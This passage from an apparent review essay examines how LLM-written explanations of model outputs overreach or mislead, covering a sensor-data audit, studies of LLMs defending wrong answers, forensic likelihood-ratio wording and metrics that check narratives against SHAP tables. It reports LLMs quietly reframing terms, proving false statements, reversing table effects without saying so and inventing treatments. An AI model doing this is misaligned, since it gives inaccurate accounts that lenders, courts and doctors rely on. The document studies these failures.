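Guessed details can also lead a reader to count evidence twice. The LLM inferred distress from the job and the card use, which the model had already used to reach its 18% risk estimate. A loan officer who puts the risk above 18% because of the distress is counting those two facts again.

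### An audit of 14,922 explanations

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often LLMs overreach when they explain data about a person. From three collections of phone and wearable data from US college students, they picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or self-reported mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If daily values followed a bell curve, about one day in six would meet this low threshold, so many of these days may have needed no special explanation.

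For each day, an LLM received the student's usual values and three days of data, and had to explain what may have contributed to the drop. Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of evidence. The smallest set held activity, sleep and mood. The middle set added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest added context such as location, term dates or, in one collection, assignment deadlines. They also compared two prompts. The open prompt placed few limits on the explanation, although it did tell the LLM to be honest about uncertainty, separate observations from interpretations and flag weak or missing evidence. The evidence-bounded prompt turned such reminders into rules:

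- use only the listed evidence, and propose no cause that can't be traced to it
- treat blank values as missing, and acknowledge important gaps
- use hedged language when the evidence is sparse or indirect
- keep observations apart from interpretations
- don't cite causes that came after the day in question

Three small LLMs (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) each explained every day under all six combinations, which produced 14,922 explanations. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded each explanation against the evidence given to the model that wrote it. The rubric had 16 yes-or-no questions: three each on causes, missing context, confidence and diagnosis, and four on timing. The overreach score is the share of questions answered yes.

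| Data collection | Open prompt | Bounded prompt | Average items marked, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | 2.7 → 1.6 |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | 2.2 → 1.3 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.142 | 0.090 | 2.3 → 1.4 |

A score of 0.168 is an average over items, not the share of explanations that overreached, and a single claim can trigger several items. In one example, GPT-5-nano offered reasons for a student's low mood, and one or two sentences might have been enough to trigger all five items the grader marked: an unsupported cause, an association treated as a cause, a speculative mechanism, overstated certainty and an overgeneralised conclusion.

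Causal claims were the most common kind of overreach. Under the open prompt, the grader marked 30% to 39% of the causal items, depending on the collection, and the three causal items made up at least 40% of all the overreach it found. It marked 23% to 26% of the confidence items and 17% to 22% of the diagnosis items. The LLMs almost never got the order of events wrong. They usually described the low day correctly and then attributed it to something like stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

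The LLM failed to deal with missing data in only 2% to 4% of the relevant items, but both prompts included a summary of the missing data and an instruction to take it into account. The low rate may not apply to a lender's prompt that contains only the top four attributions, because that prompt has no such summary.

More evidence did not reliably reduce overreach. Under the open prompt, the average overreach score for StudentLife was 0.170 with the least evidence and 0.168 with the most. In the other two collections, the average fell from 0.164 to 0.125 and from 0.165 to 0.102. Llama and Qwen accounted for those falls, while GPT-5-nano's scores rose slightly in all three collections. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the risk is highest when the evidence is rich enough for a plausible story but too weak to establish a cause. For example, a deadline in a student's calendar lets an LLM write about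 academic pressure even though the calendar doesn't show whether the student felt any, and a thick loan file could have the same effect.

The bounded prompt's effect varied widely between models. It cut GPT-5-nano's scores by about 60%, but Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. Llama's scores fell overall but rose in a few conditions where they were already very low. Some of the remaining overreach was cautiously worded. In one case, Llama wrote under the bounded prompt that it could not determine conclusively why a student had been inactive, but still offered interpretations, and the grader marked five items. As Zhu and colleagues point out, "could reflect fatigue" still overreaches if nothing in the data indicates fatigue.

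In one of their examples, the explanation went far beyond the evidence. A record gave 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day, yet the processed data counted it as a day of unusually poor sleep. GPT-5-nano described the value as anomalous for that student and suggested possible causes. The most likely cause is surely a data error, since no day has 25 hours.

The scoring is open to dispute, because the prompt asked what may have contributed to the bad day, yet the grader marked down any factor that the evidence didn't support. A student who asks an app for ideas may welcome a hedged guess. The scoring is easier to defend for a file that someone else will act on, because a lender or a court can treat a guess as a finding.

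The human check was also limited. Two of the researchers independently graded 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. They agreed on 86% of individual items, but the answer to most items was no. Two people who each answered yes at random 12% of the time, roughly the average rate in the study, would agree on 79% of items. The two researchers' scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's effect in any collection. Averaging over thousands of explanations removes random differences, but it can't remove a consistent bias in Claude, the LLM judge. The researchers compared their grades with each other's, not with Claude's.

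These were accounts of students' sleep, activity and mood, not official reports, and Zhu and colleagues tested no larger models. It isn't obvious whether larger models would overreach more or less. Llama, the smaller of the two models whose sizes are public, overreached least because it stayed closer to the record, while Qwen and GPT-5-nano wrote fuller narratives. GPT-5-nano also improved most when given clear rules. The audit is good evidence that unsupported causes are the main form of overreach in this kind of text, but it doesn't establish the rates for credit memos.

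### When the output being explained is wrong

The audit could not test whether the explanations were right, because nobody knew why the students had bad days. A bank's explanation system has the further problem that it must explain every output of the credit model, including the wrong ones.

In 2024, Ajwani and colleagues tested whether LLMs could make wrong answers more convincing. For each of 500 common-sense questions, they picked a wrong answer that was only slightly worse than the right one. GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo then argued for the wrong answers. Online workers rated how convincing the answers were, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the arguments. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's arguments, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

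Only GPT-4's arguments had a large effect, and even that is uncertain. The ratings before any argument should have been about the same for all three LLMs, since the wrong answers were the same. But they differed by up to 0.78, more than any of the arguments changed them, and Ajwani and colleagues report poor agreement among the workers. They also prompted the LLMs to convince the audience and not to acknowledge that other options were possible. The study therefore shows what LLMs could do on request, but gives little evidence of what they do when asked only for an explanation.

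In another task, the LLMs had to say whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence described two young boys throwing pebbles into a body of water. The second, that two boys were doing this, plainly follows from it. When asked to defend the answer "neutral", GPT-4 wrote that the second sentence was accurate but not a comprehensive summary, which changes what "neutral" means without saying so. An LLM grader found such reframing in more than 90% of the arguments for this task.

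A newer study, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did not include an instruction to persuade. GPT-5.4 mini answered questions about medical images, charts and photographs, then wrote an ordinary justification for each answer. Fourteen LLM judges saw the image, question and answer, with or without the justification.

| What the judges saw | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
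|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer and ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |

The justifications made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they told them apart. Deliberately persuasive arguments reduced rejection of wrong answers by about the same amount, so the instruction to convince may have mattered less in 2024 than it seemed. Text with nothing specific to the question did not have this effect. The judges appear to have responded to reasons that fitted the answer, even though they could have checked those reasons against the image.

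Justifications misled the open models most, all of which had at most 32 billion parameters. Stronger judges may be harder to mislead, but GPT-5.4 still rejected fewer wrong answers with justifications (27.1%) than without them (35.4%). Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw justifications, although Luna was misled on a second set of questions.

Cai and colleagues studied LLM judges. The closest recent test on people is the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which arguments for an answer raised acceptance of wrong answers only slightly. Palod and colleagues also asked readers whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Readers said yes for 83% of the after-the-fact arguments, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 had produced on the way to the answer. A different LLM, DeepSeek V3, had written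 the arguments, so the arguments could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer.

There is some evidence that LLMs write poor justifications for wrong answers. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that explanations written to fit an incorrect label were redundant and confused, and contained misreadings of the text. Ajwani and colleagues deliberately chose wrong answers that were nearly right, which may explain the difference. If so, the explanations would be most misleading in close cases, such as an applicant at 18% against a limit of 15%.

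LLMs may also refuse to defend a statement they can identify as false. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered 504 competition problems from 2025 so that the statements to be proved were false but plausible. GPT-5, the best of the ten LLMs tested, produced a proof anyway in 29% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70%. More capable models tended to do this less often, and newer ones may do better. On the problems that asked for a full proof, GPT-5 produced a proof of the false statement 22% of the time if it could solve the original problem, and 48% if it couldn't.

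Better models may therefore catch more errors when there is a contradiction to find, but a loan file rarely contains one. An 18% risk of default is compatible with both default and repayment, so an LLM asked to explain why the applicant is a bad risk has no false statement to detect, however capable it is. Ajwani and colleagues advise developers not to use LLMs to explain wrong answers, but a lender doesn't know which of its refusals are wrong when it writes the refusal letters.

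## Putting the strength of evidence into words

Forensic laboratories partly solve the problem of vague words like "likely" by calculating a likelihood ratio and looking up a fixed phrase for it, such as "moderate support", in a table called a verbal scale. This works only if the phrase keeps its defined meaning whenever someone handles the report or an LLM shortens or simplifies it.

### One ratio, several phrases

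*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives a scale based on the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). Two newer documents each give a scale with different wording. One is from SWGDAM (2025), a working group of DNA scientists from the United States and Canada, and the other is the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales.

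| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI-based scale | SWGDAM | England and Wales: the observations are… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | weak support | limited support | slightly more probable (from about 3) |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support | limited support | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support | moderate support | much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support | moderate support | very much more probable |
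| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong support | strong support | (no phrase) |
| Over 1 million | extremely strong support | very strong support | (no phrase) |

"Moderate support" means a ratio between 10 and 100 on one scale and between 100 and 10,000 on another. Statisticians outside forensic science use stronger words for small ratios. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* cites a convention under which a ratio from 30 to 100 is "very strong evidence". A ratio of 50 could be limited, moderate or very strong, depending on which scale the writer used.

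The international standard, Part 4 of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), also known as ISO 21043-4, doesn't settle the matter, because its example opinion scales appear only in an annex provided for information. The English guidance is broadly compatible with the standard but openly uses different terminology.

The English scale stops at 10,000 because it covers ratios based on limited data. On this scale, a ratio below about 3 does not help in choosing between the hypotheses. The whole file in the invented loan case has a ratio of about 2, so it would fall into that group.

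### Where the number comes from

A phrase from a scale can be no more reliable than the ratio it is based on. Software calculates the ratio for DNA from population data, but experts have to estimate it for many other kinds of evidence, sometimes from experience alone. The Forensic Science Regulator allows this but requires experts to disclose it and to say that other experts are likely to differ.

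Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common particular handwriting features are and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. Suppose a feature occurs in 5% of writers and the suspect certainly has it. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.05, or 20. An examiner who estimates the frequency at 25% will get a ratio of 4 and report "weak support" instead of "moderate support".

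Some phrases may also imply stronger evidence than a discipline can provide. The facial identification study found that the ratios its data supported were modest compared with the verbal statements in published scales. It attributes the gap to the influence of DNA's enormous ratios on how people built the scales. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises a similar concern about the terms firearms examiners use. An LLM that copied such a phrase exactly would still overstate the evidence.

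### From a ratio of 20 to a probability of 2%

Consider an invented burglary. The burglar left a shoe mark, and the suspect owns shoes with the same sole pattern. One in 20 other people who could have left the mark also owns such shoes, so the likelihood ratio is 20. If 1,000 people could have left the mark and nothing else singles out the suspect, the prior odds are 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = 20 × 1/999 ≈ 0.020

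which is a probability of about 2%. Counting heads gives the same answer. Of the 999 other people, about 50 own shoes with this pattern, and the suspect is one of about 51 who do.

The evidence was useful. It made the suspect about 20 times more likely to be the source, but it started from a very low probability. With other evidence in the case, the same shoe mark would lead somewhere else:

| Probability before the shoe evidence | Probability after it |
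|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

"Moderate support" is the correct ENFSI phrase in every row, because it describes the shoe evidence alone. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests including a table like this in reports to show readers that the likelihood ratio is not the same as the probability of the hypothesis.

### How "supports" becomes "probably true"

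An editor who wanted a shorter and plainer report might revise the finding like this:

1. The observations are 20 times more probable if the suspect's shoe left the mark than if another shoe did.
2. The observations give moderate support to the suspect's shoe, rather than another shoe, having left the mark.
3. The evidence supports the view that the suspect's shoe left the mark.
4. The suspect's shoe probably left the mark.
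5. The suspect was at the scene.

Each revision looks minor, but together they turn a correct statement into one that the evidence comes nowhere near establishing.

Morrison and colleagues don't regard a statement such as "moderate support" as a likelihood ratio, because once the words replace the number, the statement no longer compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If "rather than another shoe" is also cut, readers can't see that two hypotheses were compared. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts not to claim "support" when they have only one proposition to consider, and warns against "consistent with" because the findings may be just as consistent with the alternative. Most generated explanations of the kind described earlier have this fault, since they give reasons for a default or a diagnosis but no assessment of how well the same facts fit anything else.

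Writing "probably" introduces the best-known error in forensic reasoning, the transposed conditional, also called the prosecutor's fallacy. The error is to confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. There is a 5% chance that another person's shoe would have this pattern. Someone who makes the error concludes that there is only a 5% chance that another person left the mark, and therefore a 95% chance that the suspect did. The correct figure in the example is 2%.

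As the table shows, a likelihood ratio of 20 leads to a probability of 95% if the prior odds are even. People who mistake the ratio for the odds of the hypothesis therefore assume, usually without noticing, that the suspect was as likely as not to be the source before anyone looked at the shoes.

Concluding from the shoe that the suspect was present is a different mistake, because somebody else could have worn the shoes. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to make clear whether they are addressing the source of a trace, what a person did, or an offence, and to choose neutral verbs. Its examples include "pushed" and "shoved", or "coughed" and "spat", which an LLM might use interchangeably to vary its wording.

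The guidance also includes a sentence for reports, explaining that the level of support doesn't make one proposition more likely to be true than the other. Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, also recommend stating what the results do not mean. An LLM asked for a summary could easily cut such a sentence as boilerplate.

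### How lay readers weigh the statements

Psychologists can measure how much weight people give to evidence by asking them for the odds of guilt before and after they read an expert's statement. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the effective likelihood ratio. If a reader's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, the effective ratio is 4, whatever ratio the expert reported.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios to participants, often alongside other formats. Participants usually gave more weight to stronger evidence, whether they saw numbers or words. This is a minimal requirement, and people may not meet it for all ratios. From the combined results, the reviewers suspect that readers distinguish ratios on either side of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450, but not two ratios on the same side. If so, readers would treat ratios of 5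 and 50 much alike. Most of the experiments compared only two values, so the threshold is a guess that needs testing.

People's existing beliefs about a type of evidence also matter. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, recruited 541 people online and described either a DNA comparison or a shoeprint comparison. When participants answered in odds, they gave DNA evidence more weight at a ratio of 1 million than at 100. For shoeprints, a ratio of 1 million had no more effect than a ratio of 100, and "extremely strong" had no more effect than "moderately strong". Participants may not have believed that a shoeprint could be so informative. They did respond to the difference for shoeprints when the expert gave the chance of a random match, as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million, and nobody has a good explanation for that exception.

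Misinterpretations were common in the same experiment and were associated with the weight participants gave the evidence and with their verdicts. Some participants made the source probability error, which is the transposed conditional applied to who left a trace. Others made the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy. In the burglary example, this would mean arguing that the mark is worthless because about 50 other people own the same shoes, even though it ruled out some 950 people and raised the suspect's probability from 0.1% to 2%.

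Numbers alone don't prevent confusion. In another experiment in the review, participants had to pick which of two random-match probabilities was stronger evidence, and 18% wrongly chose 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10 million. They may have picked it because it is the larger probability.

The format of a conclusion may matter less in a full report than in a one-sentence test. *Current state*, a 2026 review of DNA reporting, describes a study by Bali and Martire in which readers received an entire expert report with the conclusion stated as a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a match probability of 1 in 1,000 or "strong" support. The format had no significant effect on the weight readers gave the report. Earlier studies conflict with this result. The study also used fairly strong evidence, while the clearest problem with words occurs at the weak end of the scale.

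Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't yet show which format is best. None of the 17 papers tested the form the English guidance now recommends, a verbal likelihood ratio such as "the observations are more probable if A were true than if B were true". Readers may be less likely to commit the prosecutor's fallacy with this wording than with "support", or they may skim it and remember only "A" and "more probable".

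### When weak evidence of guilt reads as evidence of innocence

Wording can also make evidence seem weaker than it is, or even make it seem to support the opposite conclusion. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments, reported in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, with undergraduates and people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants judged a defendant's guilt before and after reading expert evidence. The expert gave either a number (4.5, 450 or 495,000) or the matching phrase ("weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong").

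A ratio of 4.5 is modest evidence of guilt. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers (NASW), reports that participants who saw the number became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty, as they should have. Participants who read the words "weak or limited" became less inclined to think so. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

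A chart in slides from NSW Public Defenders shows observed ratios of 1.33, 1.18 and 0.75, apparently for "very strong", "moderately strong" and "weak or limited" evidence. From even odds, the intended ratio of 4.5 should raise the probability of guilt to 82%, but the observed ratio of 0.75 lowers it to 43%. If those labels are right, participants also gave very little weight to the "very strong" evidence, whose intended ratio was 495,000.

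The second experiment included evidence for the defence. Participants did not treat weak evidence of innocence as evidence of guilt, so the effect seems to apply only to weak evidence of guilt. This may be because people expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence and take "weak" support as a sign that the case is poor.

That inference is sometimes reasonable. If investigators searched thoroughly and a guilty person would almost certainly have left clear traces, finding only a faint one favours innocence. But a properly calculated likelihood ratio already accounts for this. A ratio of 4.5 means that such a faint trace is still more probable if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent. The participants who saw the number read it that way, so the phrase seems to have caused the misreading.

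Martire's group found the effect again in a 2014 study, in which 404 students and online participants read about a burglary trial. This time the low ratio was 5.5. As before, the effect appeared when the evidence was described as "weak or limited". It also appeared when the strength of the evidence was shown as a cross just to the right of the midpoint on a line from one hypothesis to the other, but not when it was given as the number 5.5.

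No one has yet independently tested the effect with similar material. Of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, only the two from Martire's group used a phrase as weak as "weak or limited". The other papers that tested phrases used none weaker than "moderately strong", so the absence of the effect from those papers is not evidence against it. Bali and Martire's null result at a ratio of 1,000 isn't a failed replication either.

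In response to the finding, SWGDAM replaced "weak" with "limited" in its scale. This may not help, since the phrase that backfired was "weak or limited". SWGDAM acknowledges that the new word may not be enough, and asks laboratories to explain that limited support for one proposition still means the evidence supports it more than the other. It also requires laboratories to give the number with the phrase and recommends that they print the entire scale.

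In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, rules that required hedged language were associated with less overreach. But cautious wording can misstate the evidence as badly as confident wording. If an LLM softens "moderate support" to "only limited support", some readers may take the evidence as favouring the opposite side.

### Whether LLMs keep the strength they are given

Forensic scientists are starting to use LLMs to draft their reports. Osborne, a forensic scientist in New Zealand, points out in the 2026 opinion piece *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* that a tool that shapes the wording of an expert opinion carries more risk than one that summarises administrative letters. Osborne worries that a scientist may approve polished text without looking closely because it feels complete. A change from "supports" to "indicates" would be easy to miss.

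A published test of LLMs rewriting forensic likelihood ratios may not exist yet. The closest studies cover other parts of the task, and most used models that are now old.

One of those parts is understanding probability words. Belém and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten LLMs statements in which a speaker used phrases such as "likely" or "highly unlikely", and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Seven of the ten answered much as people do. However, their answers depended more than people's did on whether the statement was actually true. In a forensic setting, an LLM that had read about a confession elsewhere in the file might describe the shoe evidence as stronger than the examiner did. A juror who then weighed the shoe evidence and the confession together would count the confession twice.

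Another part is keeping qualifications when shortening a text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 LLM summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the ten LLMs stated findings more broadly than the original texts did. In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for LLMs as for human writers. For example, "the treatment worked in this group of patients" would become "the treatment works". Cutting "rather than another shoe" is the same kind of edit. LLMs might make it as often, but that is a guess.

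Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, argue that LLMs should express doubt partly by imitating people, because readers find such language intuitive and are more likely to trust it appropriately. This is sensible for a chatbot that isn't sure of an answer, but it could do harm in a forensic report. In conversation, people mostly hedge with words such as "probably" and "might", which describe how likely a claim is to be true. The phrases on a forensic scale describe how much better the evidence fits one claim than another. If an LLM replaces "moderate support" with "probably" the sentence may sound more human, but it commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

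So a good score on probability words wouldn't show that an LLM can be trusted with a likelihood ratio. A simple, direct test would be to give an LLM reports with ratios from every band of a scale, ask for a shorter version of each, and count how often it keeps the number and both hypotheses. Researchers would also need to show the original and shortened versions to different readers and compare the effective likelihood ratios, since a summary might keep every required word and still leave a different impression. Until someone has done this, a laboratory can have its software insert the examiner's sentence unchanged and let the LLM write only the text around it.

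## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Anyone with both a generated explanation and the attribution table behind it can check whether they agree. Checking thousands of letters by hand takes too long, so researchers have automated the comparison. A self-explanation has no such table, so researchers have to test it against the LLM's behaviour.

### Comparing the text with the attribution table

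Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, use two LLMs. One writes a narrative of about ten sentences on the four inputs with the largest SHAP attributions. The other reads the narrative and extracts up to four pieces of information about each input it mentions:

- its rank, meaning how important the narrative makes it seem compared with the other inputs
- its sign, meaning whether the narrative describes it as raising or lowering the predicted probability
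- its value, if the narrative gives one
- any assumption the narrative uses to explain the effect, such as that people don't appreciate aggressive play in football

A simple program then compares the ranks, signs and values with the SHAP table. The extracting LLM doesn't see the attributions, so it can't fill in the right answer when the narrative is wrong. For rank, sign and value separately,

accuracy = extracted items that match the table / extracted items

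If a narrative mentions high card use without giving a figure, the formula leaves that value out of both counts. The assumptions are general knowledge that the writing LLM added, so they can't be checked against the table.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried this on 60 cases from three datasets on credit risk, students' results and football awards. They also wrote 60 narratives themselves. The ranges below cover four repeated runs.

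| Writer | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| Llama-3-70B | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% |
| The researchers | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% |

Rank accuracy is lowest for the LLMs partly because of how it is calculated. A narrative that swaps two of its four inputs gets both ranks wrong and scores 50%. Some of the other errors are really ambiguities, where the wording doesn't make clear which input matters more. Rank accuracy was also 13 to 19 percentage points lower with a shorter prompt that contained the same data but fewer rules about what to convey.

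All of this depends on GPT-4o, the LLM that did the extraction. To test it, the researchers shuffled the attributions in 60 tables before generating narratives from them, and the extraction flagged all 60 narratives as wrong. It also flagged eight of 60 human-written narratives. Seven of those contained real mistakes or unclear wording, and one was a false alarm. These are good results, but a shuffled table usually produces several errors in a narrative, and the extraction had to catch only one to flag it. A narrative with a single reversed sign would be a harder test.

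### When the LLM corrects the table

The same researchers gave the LLMs tables in which they had reversed the order of the four inputs and flipped every sign. If the LLMs followed these tables, the researchers expected only about 4% of the signs they reported to match the original tables. Between 15% and 31% matched, depending on the LLM. The LLMs seem to have replaced some effects that made no sense, such as goals reducing a team's chance of an award, with effects that did. In the student data, they most often corrected the effect of having previously failed classes.

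The false tables were artificial, but real models also learn strange effects, such as the one AlMarri and colleagues found for interest rates. If an LLM reversed such an effect without saying so, it would hide a possible fault in the model from the loan officer. Comparing the explanation with the table would reveal the reversal.

Measures that don't use the table were much worse at detecting the false narratives. One was cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and gives 1 if they are identical. Generated narratives had a similarity of about 0.93 to human-written ones for the same cases. When the ranks and signs were all wrong, the similarity fell by at most 0.011, presumably because the texts still discussed the same inputs in similar words.

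The researchers also tried perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to an LLM. If the LLM gives the N pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

The researchers hoped that unreasonable assumptions would have higher perplexity. When they rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not rise consistently for narratives based on the false tables, and it fell for two of the four LLMs. When an LLM has to explain an absurd effect, it tends to find a reason that sounds natural. Perplexity can therefore help identify oddly worded assumptions, but it can't show whether an assumption lacks evidence.

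### Completeness, style and coverage

A narrative can agree with the table on everything it mentions and still omit most of the table. Zytek and colleagues therefore grade Explingo's narratives separately on accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. GPT-4o grades the first three, and a formula based on word count gives the conciseness grade.

| Grade | Scale | Requirement for full marks |
|---|---|---|
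| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | Everything the text says about the inputs is correct, even if it omits some |
| Completeness | 0 to 2 | The text gives every input with its value and direction; a missing input means 0 |
| Fluency | 0 to 4 | The style matches a few sample narratives |
| Conciseness | 0 to 4 | The text stays within a set number of words per input; twice that number means 0 |

The total is 4 × accuracy + 2 × completeness + fluency + conciseness, so each grade contributes up to 4 points and the maximum is 16. An inaccurate narrative can therefore still get 12. GPT-4o marked every narrative inaccurate in one set about whether PDF files contained malware, yet their average total was 10.8. Narratives written without samples to imitate were all accurate and complete according to the same grader, but they averaged 11.3, only half a point more, because they were wordy and in the wrong style.

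Zytek and colleagues suspect that the PDF narratives received low accuracy grades partly because the grader had no information about typical file sizes and so couldn't check phrases such as "the larger file size". A reader with the same table couldn't have confirmed that the file was large either, so it would be better to include the average value of each input, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues do.

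The accuracy grader agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives. However, the researchers had adjusted its prompt until it agreed with at least 95% of those same labels, so its agreement on new narratives could well be lower. Adding five handwritten samples to the prompt for generating narratives raised the average fluency grade from 2.5 to 3.6, but lowered the share the grader marked accurate from 100% to 78%.

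Completeness treats a missing input the same way whether it is large or small. Coverage weights inputs by their attributions:

coverage = sum of the absolute attributions of the inputs mentioned / sum of all absolute attributions considered

Absolute values are necessary because attributions with opposite signs cancel out. In the invented loan case, the job and card use together add 0.75 to the log-odds, more than the total increase of 0.68. Without absolute values, a text that mentioned only those two inputs would have a coverage of 110%.

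Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, used this measure for a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and explains the prediction. They report an average coverage of 94%. The denominator leaves out attributions below 0.01 and all attributions to the "embeddings", lists of numbers that represent a patient's diagnosis codes and have no names a doctor would recognise. The model uses the embeddings, so the 94% is a share of only the explainable part of the prediction. A stricter filter could give almost any text a high coverage. For example, if a lender counted only attributions above 0.30, a text that mentioned the job and the card use would have a coverage of 100%.

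High coverage also doesn't mean the rest of the text is sound. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the LLM attributions, medical guidelines and the patient's notes, with strict rules against adding anything else, but it still added outside information. In some runs, a small LLM wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed the patient was receiving neither. They also instructed the LLM not to mention SHAP or attributions, so a doctor may not be able to tell which sentences describe the model and which come from the notes.

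### Grading the loan sentence

The overreaching sentence about the loan applicant ("Unstable employment and mounting card debt point to financial distress, making default likely") scores well on most of these measures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank | 2 of 2 correct |
| Sign | 2 of 2 correct |
| Value | None stated, so nothing to compare |
| Explingo accuracy | Probably 1 out of 1 |
| Explingo completeness | 0 out of 2, because two of the four inputs are missing |
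| Explingo conciseness | 4 out of 4 if the limit is at least four words per input |
| Coverage | 0.75 of 1.22, or 61% |

None of the checks against the table covers the claim of financial distress. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues would class it as an assumption, and they treat assumptions as a matter of plausibility. Explingo's grader might mark it as an error, but its instructions focus on values and directions.

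Completeness and coverage show that something is missing, but coverage can't show that the omission is one-sided. A text that mentioned only the job and the savings would cover 0.67 of 1.22, or 55%. It would get a lower score than the original sentence even though it gave a reason on each side. A lender that uses coverage should therefore calculate it separately for the inputs that raised the risk and those that lowered it. The original sentence would get 79% for the first group and 0% for the second.

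### Having LLMs check and revise the text

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the extraction method to correct narratives as well as grade them. An evaluator extracts the claims and reports any rank, sign or value that doesn't match the table. A critic can add instructions for fixing each error, either with fixed rules or with an LLM that condenses them. A coherence agent can suggest changes to improve the flow. The narrator then rewrites the narrative, and the process repeats.

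The study started with 100 narratives from five datasets. This was the worst of four sets of narratives, chosen to leave room for improvement. On average, 90% of the ranks, 96% of the signs and 99% of the values were correct. Yet 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error, because each has four ranks and four signs that could be wrong. The share of narratives with an error is more useful than these averages to someone who receives only one.

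The table shows how many narratives still contained an error when Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed every step. The evaluator found errors in 30 narratives at the start of these runs. This count can vary because the evaluator doesn't always extract the same claims from the same text.

| Who gives feedback | At the start | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 30 | 6 | 3 |
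| Evaluator and LLM critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Evaluator and rule-based critic | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Evaluator, LLM critic and coherence agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Evaluator, rule-based critic and coherence agent | 30 | 22 | 25 |

Claude did best with the least guidance because it could look up the correct figures in the table. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed more help. Errors remained in 14 of its narratives when the evaluator only named the kind of mistake, compared with five when an LLM critic explained how to fix them.

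The coherence agent removed most of the benefit. It sometimes suggested grouping similar inputs, which changed their order of importance, or reversing an effect to fit common sense. With Mistral Medium 3.1, 47 of the 100 final narratives had errors. Extra revisions may have caused some of them. Without the coherence agent, the process stopped as soon as a narrative was correct, but with it, every narrative went through every revision, which gave the LLM more chances to introduce errors into correct text. A lender that polishes a letter after checking it should check it again.

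He and Martens examined the remaining errors by hand and sorted them into five groups by cause:

- **Confusing instructions.** The narrator learned that a value was wrong but not what it should be, or the critic told it to move a sentence that was already in the right place.
- **Extraction mistakes.** The narrative was arguably correct, but the evaluator misread it, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" don't make the order of importance clear.
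- **Counterintuitive effects.** The narrator followed common sense instead of the table. In one case, the table showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, and the text reported the opposite.
- **Misleading advice on coherence.**
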